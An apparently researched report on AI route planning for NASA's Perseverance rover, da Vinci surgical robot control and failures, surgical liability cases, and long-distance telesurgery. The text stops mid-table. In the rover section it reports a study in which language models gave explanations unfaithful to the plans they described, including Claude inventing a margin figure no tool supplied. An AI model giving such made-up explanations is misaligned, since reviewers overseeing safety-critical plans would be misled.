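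Most public information about the drives comes from JPL's news releases and from *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Anthropic's account of its own product. Neither organisation appears to have published a technical paper. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) had good reason to cite one, since NASA funded their work on a closely related problem, but their paper, *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, cites only the news release.

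### Drafting the route

Rover planners normally draw a long route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. According to JPL, Claude used images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation models, which map the ground's height. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

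According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers first gave Claude Code, a tool for software developers, data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model then built the path in ten-metre segments, generated criticisms of its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

If each segment was ten metres long, as published, the second drive would have had about 25, but JPL's map of it shows only seven waypoints. Perhaps the model or the engineers merged most of the segments before sending the plan.

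JPL says that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says that the model did not receive the rover's own ground-level pictures. Anthropic is probably right, because JPL mentions only orbital pictures and slope data in its detailed description. Each pixel in an orbital picture from the HiRISE camera covers roughly 25 to 30 centimetres of ground, so a rock large enough to endanger a wheel may occupy only one or two pixels. Human planners can check for such rocks in the rover's pictures, at least along the nearer part of the route.

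### Checks before sending

The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables in its telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends home about itself, such as temperatures, motor currents and wheel positions. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. It also says the mission uses this simulation every day, so it was not a special precaution for a machine-drafted plan.

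Many of the half a million variables checked in the simulation probably have little to do with whether the ground is safe. A simulation is good at finding a command that the rover would reject or a turn that would take it to the wrong place. It can predict that a wheel will sink in soft sand only if the simulated ground includes that sand. If the simulated ground and the plan were based on the same orbital data, an error in that data could affect both and go undetected.

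The engineers' review was therefore the more important check on the terrain. Anthropic says they found that the plan needed only minor changes. In the one example it gives, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly than orbital pictures did, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than the model had.

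This edit may have been small, but it concerned loose sand, which the rover's navigation software can miss. A rover that strayed into the ripples might have had no warning until its wheels were slipping. *Learning to Drive on Mars* describes one attempt to fix this weakness. The researchers train software to predict from a picture of the ground how a rover's wheels and suspension will respond there, using pictures Perseverance took before crossing a piece of ground and records of how it then responded. Their trial with a real rover on Earth used large rocks on mostly flat ground, so it is not yet evidence that the software would keep a rover out of sand.

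### Who decided what

The map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the mission's drivers used the rover's pictures to determine a short stretch at the start of the second drive, so the JPL release's description of a route made "without the input of human route planners" is not quite true of that drive. The map also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas in which the rover's self-driving software could choose a path.

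That software made the decisions during the drive. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* is an animation built from the data of 10 December, in which black lines fan out ahead of the rover to show the paths it was comparing from moment to moment. Planners use such animations to understand why the rover chose one path over another. The decisions on that day divide up as follows:

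| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Where the rover should go, and for what purpose | The mission team |
| The first stretch of the route | Rover planners, using the rover's pictures |
| The waypoints for the rest | Claude drafted them; engineers corrected and approved them |
| The exact path between waypoints | The rover's navigation software, inside the keep-in zones |
| Whether to stop early | The rover, under limits that people set beforehand |

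Claude planned the drives, and the rover's own navigation software did the piloting. Claude had finished its work before the commands left Earth, and a radio signal then took about 20 minutes to reach Mars, which was 362 million kilometres away. The headline of Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* merges these two roles.

### What two drives can show

NASA describes the drives as a demonstration that generative AI could be part of rover route planning. Two successful drives are enough to show this, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such plans would fail.

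If every drive of this kind has the same chance *p* of going badly wrong, the chance that two in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)². Even if half of all such drives failed, two in a row would succeed a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one drive in a hundred would fail, a team with no other evidence would need 299 successes in a row. JPL did have other evidence, from the simulation and its knowledge of the terrain, and would not have sent a plan with a 50% chance of disaster. But that confidence came from the checks, and the rover drove the corrected route, so nobody knows how it would have fared on the model's original draft. The two accounts also don't mention how many drafts, if any, the engineers rejected before these.

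The rover's actual track on 10 December closely matched the planned one, which is mildly encouraging, because the navigation software would have had to make a visible detour if the model had overlooked a large boulder. But narrow keep-in zones would also hold the rover close to the plan, even if the plan were poor.

A comparison with human routes would be more informative, but neither JPL nor Anthropic has reported one. Planners and the model could separately draft routes across the same ground, and engineers who did not know who had drafted each route could compare their length, slopes and hazards. The test could use ground that Perseverance has already crossed, where the outcome is known, provided the old routes were not in the driving data given to the model.

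According to Anthropic's account, the engineers estimate that using Claude in this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. JPL's release does not include this figure. The text of *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) attributes it to Anthropic's account, but the article's summary box credits both NASA and Anthropic, which makes the estimate look better supported than it is. Anthropic does not report how long planning took before, how long it took in December, or whether the estimate includes preparing the data and reviewing the result.

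How much time the model saves depends on how long its routes take to review. Suppose a planner needs two hours to draw a route and one hour to check it. If a model draws the route and the check still takes one hour, the planner's time falls from three hours to one. If checking an unfamiliar route takes two hours, the saving is only a third. The planner could also save time by checking less carefully, but that would not be worth the risk to a rover that costs billions.

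Anthropic expects the saved time to allow more drives and more science. That seems plausible, but route planning isn't the only limit on driving. Perseverance also stops for scientific work, and Mark Maimone, a leader of its robotic operations, told NASA that camera glare makes the team park by mid-afternoon when driving towards the Sun. Anthropic also predicts that journeys will become more consistent. The two drives can't test this because they covered different ground. A test would need several plans for the same ground from the model and from different people.

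NASA has better evidence for another program on the rover, the On Board Planner, which was installed in late 2023. It schedules the rover's activities but does not plan its routes. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe how making these decisions on the spot saves time and energy. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the mission's scientific productivity by more than 10%. There is no comparable measurement for the December drives.

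### Reviewing a plan that someone else drafted

The correction at the sand ripples shows that reviewers can find a weakness in a route they did not draw. It helped that they had pictures the model lacked and were experienced planners who knew what ripples can do to a rover. This was also the first test of its kind, when people are likely to be most careful. After a hundred good drafts, a reviewer may start to approve them too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

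Both advantages could shrink if the method succeeds. Vandi Verma of JPL hopes that such tools will help rovers make drives of a kilometre or more with less work for the operators. The rover's pictures show nearby ground best, so on a drive that long, reviewers would have to judge most of the route from the same orbital images as the model. Anthropic also lists less time spent on training as a benefit, but planners presumably learn to recognise a bad route partly by drawing routes themselves. The simulation trials in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* suggest that people cope less well with a failure when they have not been doing the job themselves.

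JPL could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in practice plans and counting how many they find. One correction in a real plan does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the plan contained.

A reviewer might also ask the model why it chose a route. Ho and colleagues tested a similar setup with a simulated Moon rover based on VIPER, a NASA mission to look for ice near the lunar south pole. A conventional search program planned the route, and a language model answered questions about it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave answers faithful to the plan 90.9% of the time when it could consult the mission documents and run the planner, and 26.7% of the time when it had only the question. At the higher rate, a reviewer who asks ten questions has about a 60% chance of getting at least one unfaithful answer, if the errors are independent.

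The model was less consistent when the researchers asked how the planner worked or why the path went a certain way than when it looked up a number or ran the planner again. A reviewer who wants to understand a plan will ask those questions. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 how much time a plan left to spare, it added that one segment contributed 1.4 hours of the margin, a number that none of the tools had supplied. Claude's overall score for faithfulness was 65.3%, but this is hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 did the grading, and its grades agreed with the researchers' own only half the time, no better than chance.

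Ho and colleagues deliberately kept the language model out of the planning. They argue that people are more likely to trust a model that explains a finished plan, because it does not influence the decision. JPL instead had Claude plan the drives. Given these results, it is probably safer for a reviewer on the Mars team to treat the model's explanation as a hint about where to look, and to check the ground in the pictures.

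### Use since December 2025

There is no good evidence that a language model has planned another Mars drive since. *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, August 2026) still described the December drives as two demonstrations. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) reported in the present tense that NASA was testing an AI tool to prepare routes, which could mean further trials or just the two December drives. NASA's account of the distance record in October describes the rover as plotting its course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". NASA may occasionally have used a language model without publicising it, but people evidently still do the routine planning.

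### If the rover had got stuck

If Perseverance had sunk into the ripples on either day, JPL and NASA would have had to answer for it. The model's waypoints might have been among the causes, but a language model has no duties. The engineers who approved the route had the same duties as on any other drive, and they used their power to change the plan.

Investigators would have had to establish what the reviewers could have known. If the ripples had been clearly visible in the rover's pictures and the reviewers had missed them, investigators would have needed to find out how much time the reviewers had and whether they realised that the model had not received those pictures. Depending on the answers, responsibility might have lain mostly with the managers who arranged the test. If the sand had looked firm in every picture, as the crust that trapped Spirit did, a human planner might well have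 chosen the same route, and the use of a model would have mattered little.

Anthropic's position would have been different because it supplied a general-purpose model, while JPL chose the task, assembled the data and decided that the result was good enough to send. Any legal claim against the company would have depended largely on its agreement with JPL. Anthropic would have had a stronger duty to answer if it had known of a relevant defect, such as a tendency to mistake sand for rock in orbital pictures, and had not told the engineers.

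## The da Vinci system: surgery by direct remote control

A surgeon using the da Vinci system sees each movement as it happens and can stop it by keeping still, whereas rover planners learn hours later what their commands did. The console has two hand controls, a row of foot pedals and a viewer for both eyes. A cart beside the patient holds up to four arms, one with a camera and the others with thin instruments that enter the body through small incisions. An assistant next to the patient changes the instruments. The American company Intuitive Surgical makes the system, which the FDA first cleared in 2000. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) puts the number of robot-assisted operations worldwide between then and the end of 2024 at nearly 17 million.

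### From the hand to the instrument tip

When the surgeon moves one hand 30 millimetres to the left, sensors in the hand control measure the angle of each of its joints. The software uses these angles and the lengths of the metal links to calculate where the hand is and which way it points. Intuitive does not publish its control software, but engineers can study the same steps on the da Vinci Research Kit, which uses parts from retired hospital machines.

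The software then scales the movement down. At a setting of 3:1, the instrument tip moves 10 millimetres when the surgeon's hand moves 30. *Rate of Orientation Change as a New Metric* (2017) describes an experiment with the research kit that used this ratio to mimic the "fine" setting on hospital machines, and *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* gives ratios of up to 5:1. Rotation is not scaled, so if the surgeon turns a hand by 40 degrees, the tip also turns by 40 degrees.

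A surgeon's hand trembles by about 0.18 millimetres, according to *Microsurgery Robots*. Scaling down the hand's movements reduces this to 0.06 millimetres at 3:1 and 0.036 at 5:1, but the finest microsurgery needs an accuracy of 0.025. The software therefore also filters out movements that repeat more than about six times a second. Most deliberate movements are slower, but the filter goes by speed alone, so it also blunts very quick movements that the surgeon intended.

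The tip now has to move 10 millimetres to the left in the surgeon's picture. The camera may be tilted, so the software converts "left in the picture" into a direction in the room. It then works out how each joint must move. The instrument pivots where it passes through the body wall, so the part outside has to swing right for the tip to go left. If the tip is 100 millimetres beyond the pivot, the instrument has to turn by about 5.7 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 10/100. This turn alone would carry the tip along an arc, so the arm also pushes the instrument in by 0.5 millimetres. The wrist near the tip makes the third movement, bending back by 5.7 degrees to keep the jaws pointing the same way.

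Finally, a motor drives each joint towards its new angle. The research kit uses a standard rule, in which Kp and Kd are constants that engineers choose:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) + Kd × (target speed − actual speed)

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint to its target, and the second like a shock absorber that keeps it from overshooting. If tissue holds the instrument back, the gap between the two angles grows and the motor pushes harder. On most da Vinci models the surgeon cannot feel this force and has to judge it by watching the tissue stretch. The hand controls can push back, but *Soft tissue surgical robot for minimally invasive surgery* explains that this signals the limits of the arm's own movement.

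*Latency* is the delay between a command and its effect, or between an event and the operator seeing it. Intuitive's *Problem Solver* says the picture reaches the surgeon less than 16 milliseconds after the light reaches the camera. In that time, a hand moving at 100 millimetres a second travels 1.6 millimetres, and the instrument tip moves about half a millimetre. Latency becomes a serious problem only when the surgeon and patient are in different cities.

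### The clutch, the head sensor and faults

At 3:1 scaling, moving the tip 10 centimetres takes 30 centimetres of hand movement, so the surgeon soon runs out of room. Pressing a clutch pedal disconnects the hand controls while the instruments hold still. The surgeon returns both hands to a comfortable position and releases the pedal, and the software measures the next movement from there, much as a computer does when someone lifts a mouse and puts it down elsewhere. Another pedal switches a hand control to a different arm. With three instruments, the surgeon can control only two at a time, and the third may be outside the camera's view.

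A sensor in the viewer detects whether the surgeon's head is in place. According to the guide to the research kit (dVRK), the instruments by default follow the hand controls only when it is. A surgeon who leans back to talk to a nurse therefore can't move a blade by accident. But the sensor doesn't detect whether the surgeon is paying attention. A surgeon looking into the viewer also can't see the rest of the room. Beane (2020) points out in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* that if one of the robot's arms hits the patient's head, the surgeon won't know unless someone says so. The people at the bedside therefore do part of the monitoring, even though the surgeon commands every movement.

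The system also monitors itself for faults, such as a joint that does not follow its command. When it finds one, it stops the arms and displays an error code. Staff can clear some faults and continue, while others require a restart. The da Vinci can use stopping as its fallback because people in the room can finish the operation without it, whereas a pacemaker that stopped could kill its patient.

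Staff first have to get the robot out of the way. They open the instrument's jaws, with a release tool if necessary, so it does not tear the tissue it is holding. They then take out the instruments, detach the arms from the tubes in the incisions and move them aside. If the power has failed, they can push the arms away by force. Meanwhile the surgeon leaves the console and puts on a sterile gown and gloves. The Royal College's guidance includes this emergency procedure in its training list and mentions that some teams assign the roles before each operation.

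### Small decisions that the software makes

Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, class the da Vinci as direct control, the lowest of their four categories. They add that the software converts the surgeon's hand movements into movements of the robot's joints, a step hidden from the surgeon that is arguably a form of automation. Newer models also help to set up the robot and change its instruments, according to Intuitive's list of features.

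| Matter to settle | What people do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tip goes | The surgeon moves a hand | Calculates the joint movements |
| How closely the tip follows the hand | The surgeon picks a scale | Removes fast movements as tremor |
| Whether the hands are connected | The surgeon uses the clutch | Disconnects them if the head is not in place or it detects a fault |
| Where a replacement instrument stops | The assistant inserts it | Guides it back to the intended position |
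| How the arms stand at the start | The team prepares the patient and the cart | Guides the setup |

Intuitive's *About da Vinci Systems* tells patients, "Robots don't perform surgery. Your surgeon performs surgery". The surgeon does choose what to cut, but a software fault could send the instrument's tip to the wrong place even if the surgeon's hand moved perfectly. The surgeon could then override the system only by stopping, since nobody can correct a joint calculation in the middle of a stitch.

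### Force feedback and da Vinci 5

The FDA cleared the latest model, da Vinci 5, in March 2024. Some of its instruments contain sensors that measure how hard they push and pull on tissue, and motors in the hand controls let the surgeon feel some of that force. Intuitive reported that surgeons in preclinical tests put up to 43% less force on tissue with this feature, but this does not show that patients recover better. If a sensor reads too low, a surgeon who relies on it may pull too hard. The surgeon still commands every movement, so da Vinci 5 has the same level of autonomy as earlier models.

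In September 2026, da Vinci 5 received the CE mark for heart surgery in adults, which allows it to be sold in Europe for that use. Kelly (2026) notes in *Intuitive expands push into cardiac market with CE mark* that surgeons in France and Germany first used a da Vinci on the heart in 1998, but that Intuitive turned to other operations because its early models had technical limits. The company now plans to work with professional societies to set up training for heart surgeons.

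Intuitive also offers surgeons a record that combines video of the operation with data on the robot's movements. The record could help surgeons improve and, after an accident, show who was at the controls and what the instruments did. But if lawyers could use these records, surgeons might be less willing to review their mistakes with colleagues. NASA separates accident investigations from discipline for a similar reason.

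### What the adverse-event reports contain

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected the reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013 and sorted the written descriptions by computer, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. About 98% came from manufacturers and distributors. The main technical problems were these:

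| Problem | Reports | With injury | With death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical sparks, or damaged insulating covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved or switched on without a command, or did not respond | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss of video or a blurred picture | 275 | 18 | 0 |

The sparks came from instruments that cut or seal tissue with an electric current. If the insulating cover has a hole, the current can jump to healthy tissue nearby. System errors injured few people, but in 62% of these errors the team switched to another kind of surgery. That suggests switching usually works, though it makes the operation longer or more invasive.

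The causes of death are much less clear. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that most death reports from before 2013 contained little or no information about what had happened. About a third gave the ordinary risks of surgery as the cause, and 7% gave mistakes by the operator. In the full set of reports, only 9 of the 144 deaths appear alongside a technical fault.

Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the reports by the number of operations and got about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000, a rate that hardly changed after 2007. They treat such estimates as lower bounds because many events go unreported. The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to file them. The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013, after news stories, lawsuits and an FDA inquiry had drawn attention to the robot. Before 2013, 62% of injury reports involved a malfunction, but over the whole period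 only about a third did, so most of the 2013 reports probably did not involve one. Intuitive had also changed its rules for reporting malfunctions in 2012.

The reports leave out many deaths, as heart surgery shows. They include 52 deaths per 100,000 operations on the heart, chest, head and neck, or 0.05%, but the conventional valve operation that Stephen Pettitt could have had in Newcastle carried a 1–2% risk of death. The database is meant to cover only deaths in which someone suspected the device, not every death after surgery, so it cannot show whether patients do better or worse with a robot than without one.

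Some malfunctions result from how the robot controls its joints. In November 2013 Intuitive recalled 1,386 systems because friction could make an arm stall and then suddenly catch up with the surgeon's hand. The motor pushes harder as the gap between the joint's target angle and its actual angle grows, so force builds up while the joint sticks and makes it jump when it comes free.

Other harms involve no fault to report. Ramirez and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to open surgery or to surgery through small incisions. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the women in the open-surgery group were alive without cancer, compared with 86% in the small-incision group. Only about 16% of the small-incision operations used a robot, so the trial does not establish that the da Vinci in particular gives worse results. But a tumour that returns two years after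 an operation that went smoothly would be unlikely to appear in the FDA's database, and finding the difference required comparing groups of patients.

### The operation in Newcastle

A month before the 2015 operation, Pettitt's surgeon, who had turned down training on the robot, asked the clinical director of heart surgery for permission to operate. According to BBC News' *Robot surgery experts 'left theatre before end of heart operation'*, the director told the inquest that he agreed "slightly hesitantly", knowing that proctors would be present. Penningtons says Pettitt was told the operation would be the hospital's first of its kind. It was also the surgeon's first, which matters at least as much to a patient deciding whether to have the operation.

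The team found that some stitches were out of line, and blood covered the camera. The camera is the console surgeon's only view of the heart, whereas a surgeon at an open chest can wipe the blood away and look again. To repair a valve, surgeons clamp off the heart's blood supply, and an expert told the inquest that they grow nervous after two or three hours. Pettitt's blood supply was clamped for more than six hours, the Oxford Times reports. None of the staff had known that the proctors were leaving.

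The team had not agreed beforehand when it would give up on the robot and open the chest. This may have mattered as much as the missing training. Rover planners set a time limit before a drive because they cannot intervene once it starts. A surgical team can intervene, but a surgeon who has spent four hours on a repair has strong reasons to try for another half hour. A limit such as "convert after three hours of clamping" would have let anyone in the room ask whether it was time to open the chest.

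Police interviewed the surgeon, and no criminal charges followed. The coroner asked the hospital trust to write a policy on proctors, and in January 2019 she sent the Royal College of Surgeons of England a formal report on preventing future deaths (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Stephen Pettitt*, 2019). The College had already agreed that the country needed much clearer guidelines (Royal College of Surgeons of England, *RCS statement on need for national guidelines*, 2018).

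Britain has no national minimum for training in robotic surgery, so the College's guidance of December 2025 suggests at least 30 hours on a simulator or laboratory models, then ten operations with a proctor, or five for surgeons who have completed a robotic fellowship. The College admits that the evidence for these numbers is sparse. As in Newcastle, a proctor from Europe or the United States still cannot legally take over an operation in Britain. The College has asked the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, to confirm that it will grant visiting proctors temporary registration.

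### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

Fred Taylor had prostate cancer. On 9 September 2008, a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State removed his prostate with a da Vinci. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 such operations by hand but only two with the robot, both under a proctor, and Taylor's was his first robotic operation without a proctor.

In its training, Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases at first. It warned that patients should have a body mass index below 30 and no previous surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. Intuitive also warned that patients should lie tilted steeply with the head down, but the surgeon did not tilt Taylor that way because of his weight. The surgeon later testified that he had known Taylor "was not an optimal candidate".

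During the operation, the surgeon found a tear in the wall of the rectum. He switched to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor then suffered respiratory and kidney failure, infection, incontinence, and nerve and muscle damage that left him unable to walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive. The other defendants settled before trial. Intuitive's own expert told the jury that the surgeon had been negligent, and the jury found that the company had given him adequate warnings. Taylor's widow appealed because the trial judge had declined to tell the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

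She won in the Washington Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017). The majority relied on a state law that requires adequate warnings "with the product". Because the hospital had bought the product, Intuitive had to warn the hospital. Intuitive had relied on a doctrine that lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor passes on the risks. The court replied that a doctor has no such role between a manufacturer and a hospital. It compared the robot to an aircraft, whose maker gives a manual to the airline as well as to the pilots.

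The court argued on practical grounds that hospitals decide which surgeons may use the robot. Harrison approved surgeons after two supervised operations, the number Intuitive required, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations. A hospital that knew the risks could have set a stricter rule.

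The Washington State Hospital Association sided with Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not best placed to choose a patient's operation. That is true, but a hospital can bar heavy patients from a surgeon's first ten cases without choosing anyone's treatment. A better objection is that the surgeon already had the warnings and went ahead anyway, so sending the hospital another copy might have changed nothing. That depends on whether Harrison would have acted on the warnings, which is a question of fact for a jury.

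The court did not decide that question. It cancelled the verdict and ordered a new trial, in which the jury would judge the warnings under strict liability, which applies whether or not the company was careless. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected few other states to follow it. Both wrote from firms that represent businesses, but their caution about the ruling's reach is sensible because it rests on the wording of one state's law.

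### Trainees who mostly watch

Surgeons in training, called residents, have traditionally learned by operating beside an expert. The researcher Matt Beane spent two years studying how they learn with the da Vinci. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reports that his fieldwork covered 94 operations over 478 hours at five American hospitals, plus interviews at 13 more.

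Beane describes a resident who helps remove a prostate by hand. Both surgeons have their hands in the patient for most of the operation, and the resident leads while the senior surgeon guides her. Six months later, she assists at a robotic version. With the robot, the senior surgeon can do the whole operation alone and knows she would be slower, so she will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of the four hours. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control by tapping a screen. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane's estimate that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

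Open surgery needs a second pair of skilled hands, but the da Vinci gives one surgeon direct control of all the instruments. This took away much of the trainee's work without automating it.

*Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane's paper on the fieldwork, reports that only a minority of the residents became competent, and that they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics early, at the expense of general training. They rehearsed alone, and one watched a video of the same procedure about 200 times. The simulator often ran only on the real console, so they had to wait for an empty operating room. They also looked for operations with little expert supervision, for instance in departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well than they did.

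That last method may produce good surgeons, but the patients bear the risk, probably without knowing. Residents who found no such method could still graduate. One senior surgeon, quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), said of graduates from top programmes, "They watched it happen." A hospital could not have learned from their certificates that they lacked practice.

Beane found a gap in practice at leading teaching hospitals but did not measure what happened to patients. Second consoles and better simulators may have narrowed the gap since. The Royal College now recommends a second console for systems like the da Vinci, so that a proctor can hand over control in stages and take it back at any moment. Even then, the trainee can operate only if the senior surgeon allows the time.

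### Duties away from the console

Both surgeons deserve a good part of the blame, because they commanded every movement and went ahead knowing that they lacked experience. But other people also had duties, and could have stopped each operation before the first incision.

A hospital decides who may operate, on which patients and after how much practice. The hospital in Newcastle approved an operation that depended on proctors without making sure they would stay. The Royal College wants every hospital with a robot to have a committee that approves each surgeon and checks the results. Trainers have to judge whether a surgeon is ready, and a proctor who leaves early can no longer judge or help the surgeon. In Britain a proctor's first duty is to the patient, but the College says that in other countries it is to the surgeon being taught.

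Intuitive, the maker, is in the most awkward position because it trains surgeons, lists more than 1,400 proctors and earns money when hospitals use its machines, which gives it a reason to keep training short. Under the College's guidance, companies should teach surgeons to use the device and leave teaching the operation to others, but they may also arrange proctors who teach both. The College found no robust rules in Britain that divide responsibility between the technology and the surgeon.

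Hospitals can require more practice without waiting for such rules. Taylor was the surgeon's third robotic patient and the first he operated on without a proctor. If Harrison had required ten supervised operations, a proctor would have been in the room for Taylor's.

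## Surgery over long-distance networks

In September 2001, surgeons at a console in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, France. Their robot, Zeus, an early rival of the da Vinci, copied the surgeon's hand movements in much the same way, but its commands and pictures crossed the Atlantic. Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, who performed the operation, describe it in *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (2002).

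The surgeons worked from a France Telecom office in Manhattan because the American hospital they had hoped to use lacked a suitable connection. The company reserved 10 megabits a second on a fibre-optic network, gave the robot's movements priority over other data, and kept an identical line as a backup. The surgeons saw the result of each hand movement after 155 milliseconds, and the delay stayed constant throughout.

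A second team in Strasbourg inflated the patient's abdomen, inserted the tubes and set up the robot's arms. During the 54-minute operation, they changed the instruments, exposed the tissue, applied the clips and coordinated with New York by phone on the current that seals blood vessels. The New York surgeons cut the gallbladder free. A surgeon in Strasbourg then took it out, and the team closed the incisions. The patient went home after 48 hours.

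*Fiber-optics make telesurgery first* (2002) puts the whole team at 40 people, and Brower (2002), in *The cutting edge in surgery*, puts the cost at more than a million euros. The Strasbourg group had already done 25 robotic gallbladder operations without a long-distance connection, so the patient did not need a surgeon in New York, and the purpose of the operation was to test the connection.

### Practice in 2026

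Progress was slow for two decades. In 2003, surgeons in Hamilton, Canada, began operating on patients in North Bay, 400 kilometres away, over a commercial network. In *Remote telesurgery in humans*, Barba, Stramiello and colleagues (2022) searched for every published case up to 2020 and found 72 patients and one cadaver. More than half of the patients were in the Canadian series.

Remote operations have since become more frequent, mostly with Chinese and Indian robots. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* (Pazzaglia, Pasquini and colleagues, 2025) cites a conference count of over 100 remote operations by 2024 with one Chinese robot, the Toumai. There seems to be no reliable worldwide total for 2026. Published cases come from China, India, Brazil, Belgium and elsewhere, and some cross borders. In June 2025 a surgeon at AdventHealth, an American hospital group, removed the prostate of a patient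 in Angola. In March 2026 a surgeon at The London Clinic used a Toumai to do the same operation on a patient in Gibraltar, 2,400 kilometres away. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes a lung operation performed from more than 8,000 kilometres away with another robot, the Shurui.

Intuitive has been more cautious. In July 2025 it linked a da Vinci 5 in Strasbourg to a console in the US state of Georgia, but Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive shows off telesurgery capabilities in transatlantic demonstration* quotes the warning that "there's still a long way to go".

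Permission to operate remotely varies by country. The Angolan operation took place under an FDA exemption for a clinical trial, and American guidance is still at the draft stage. Toumai has had European certification for gynaecology since May 2024, but Pazzaglia and colleagues still called their remote operation experimental. Japan has the most detailed rules. Mori, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition*, distinguish three arrangements:

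- In *telementoring*, a distant expert gives advice by voice and by drawing on the local surgeon's screen.
- In *telesurgical support*, the expert operates the robot for part of the procedure, and a local surgeon can finish without help.
- In *full telesurgery*, there is no surgeon beside the patient. Japan does not allow this.

### Where the delay comes from

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. The signals in 2001 covered more than 14,000 kilometres there and back, which takes at least 70 milliseconds, and engineers measured a network delay of 78 to 80 milliseconds. Nearly half of the total delay of 155 milliseconds came from other sources, mainly video coding. One computer compresses each picture to fit it through the line, and another unpacks it. This takes about 50 milliseconds on some newer equipment, however short the distance. The robot's motors and joints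 also take time to respond.

Distance is often a poor guide to delay. The longest delay Barba and colleagues found was 280 milliseconds, in an experiment on a cadaver only 15 kilometres away over a 5G mobile network. Mobile data still passes through older equipment and shares capacity with other users. On dedicated lines in China, a round trip between Beijing and Urumqi, 2,800 kilometres apart, took 47.5 milliseconds. That figure excludes video coding, so it isn't directly comparable with the 155 milliseconds of 2001.

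### How delay affects the surgeon

Suppose a surgeon's hand moves at 100 millimetres a second and the robot scales this down to a third. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the instrument travels 5 millimetres before the surgeon sees it move. A surgeon who waits to see the instrument reach its target before stopping will overshoot by about that much, so the natural response is to slow down or move in short steps.

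A varying delay is harder to adapt to than a constant one, because the surgeon cannot tell whether the instrument has stopped or the picture is late. Barba and colleagues complain that most publications give only the average delay. An average can hide large differences in variation. Among the Chinese links, the one between Beijing and Hangzhou had an average delay of 30.6 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5.7, while three others had standard deviations below 0.1.

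Networks also lose data. If each message were an instruction to move one millimetre further left, a lost message would leave the instrument in the wrong place. Ghodoussi and Butner, in *Tele-medicine system that transmits an entire state of a subsystem*, a patent from the makers of Zeus, avoid this by sending the full state of the hand controls every time, so the next message makes up for the lost one. One lost command hardly matters on a robot that receives 1,000 a second, but after a longer gap the surgeon's hand may have moved a long way, and the instrument must not jump to catch up.

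Delay is a particular problem for force feedback. The surgeon feels the tissue's resistance late and pushes too far. The hand control then pushes back too hard, and both the surgeon's hand and the control can start to oscillate. Stanford, which is offering to license a remedy, says existing systems become unstable at delays of around 100 milliseconds.

### How much delay is too much

In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues tested 34 people on a robot with delays of up to 300 milliseconds. Because organs move with breathing and the heartbeat, they put the targets on a platform that slid from side to side 12 times a minute. Earlier experiments had used stationary targets. The table gives completion times in seconds.

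| Task | No delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
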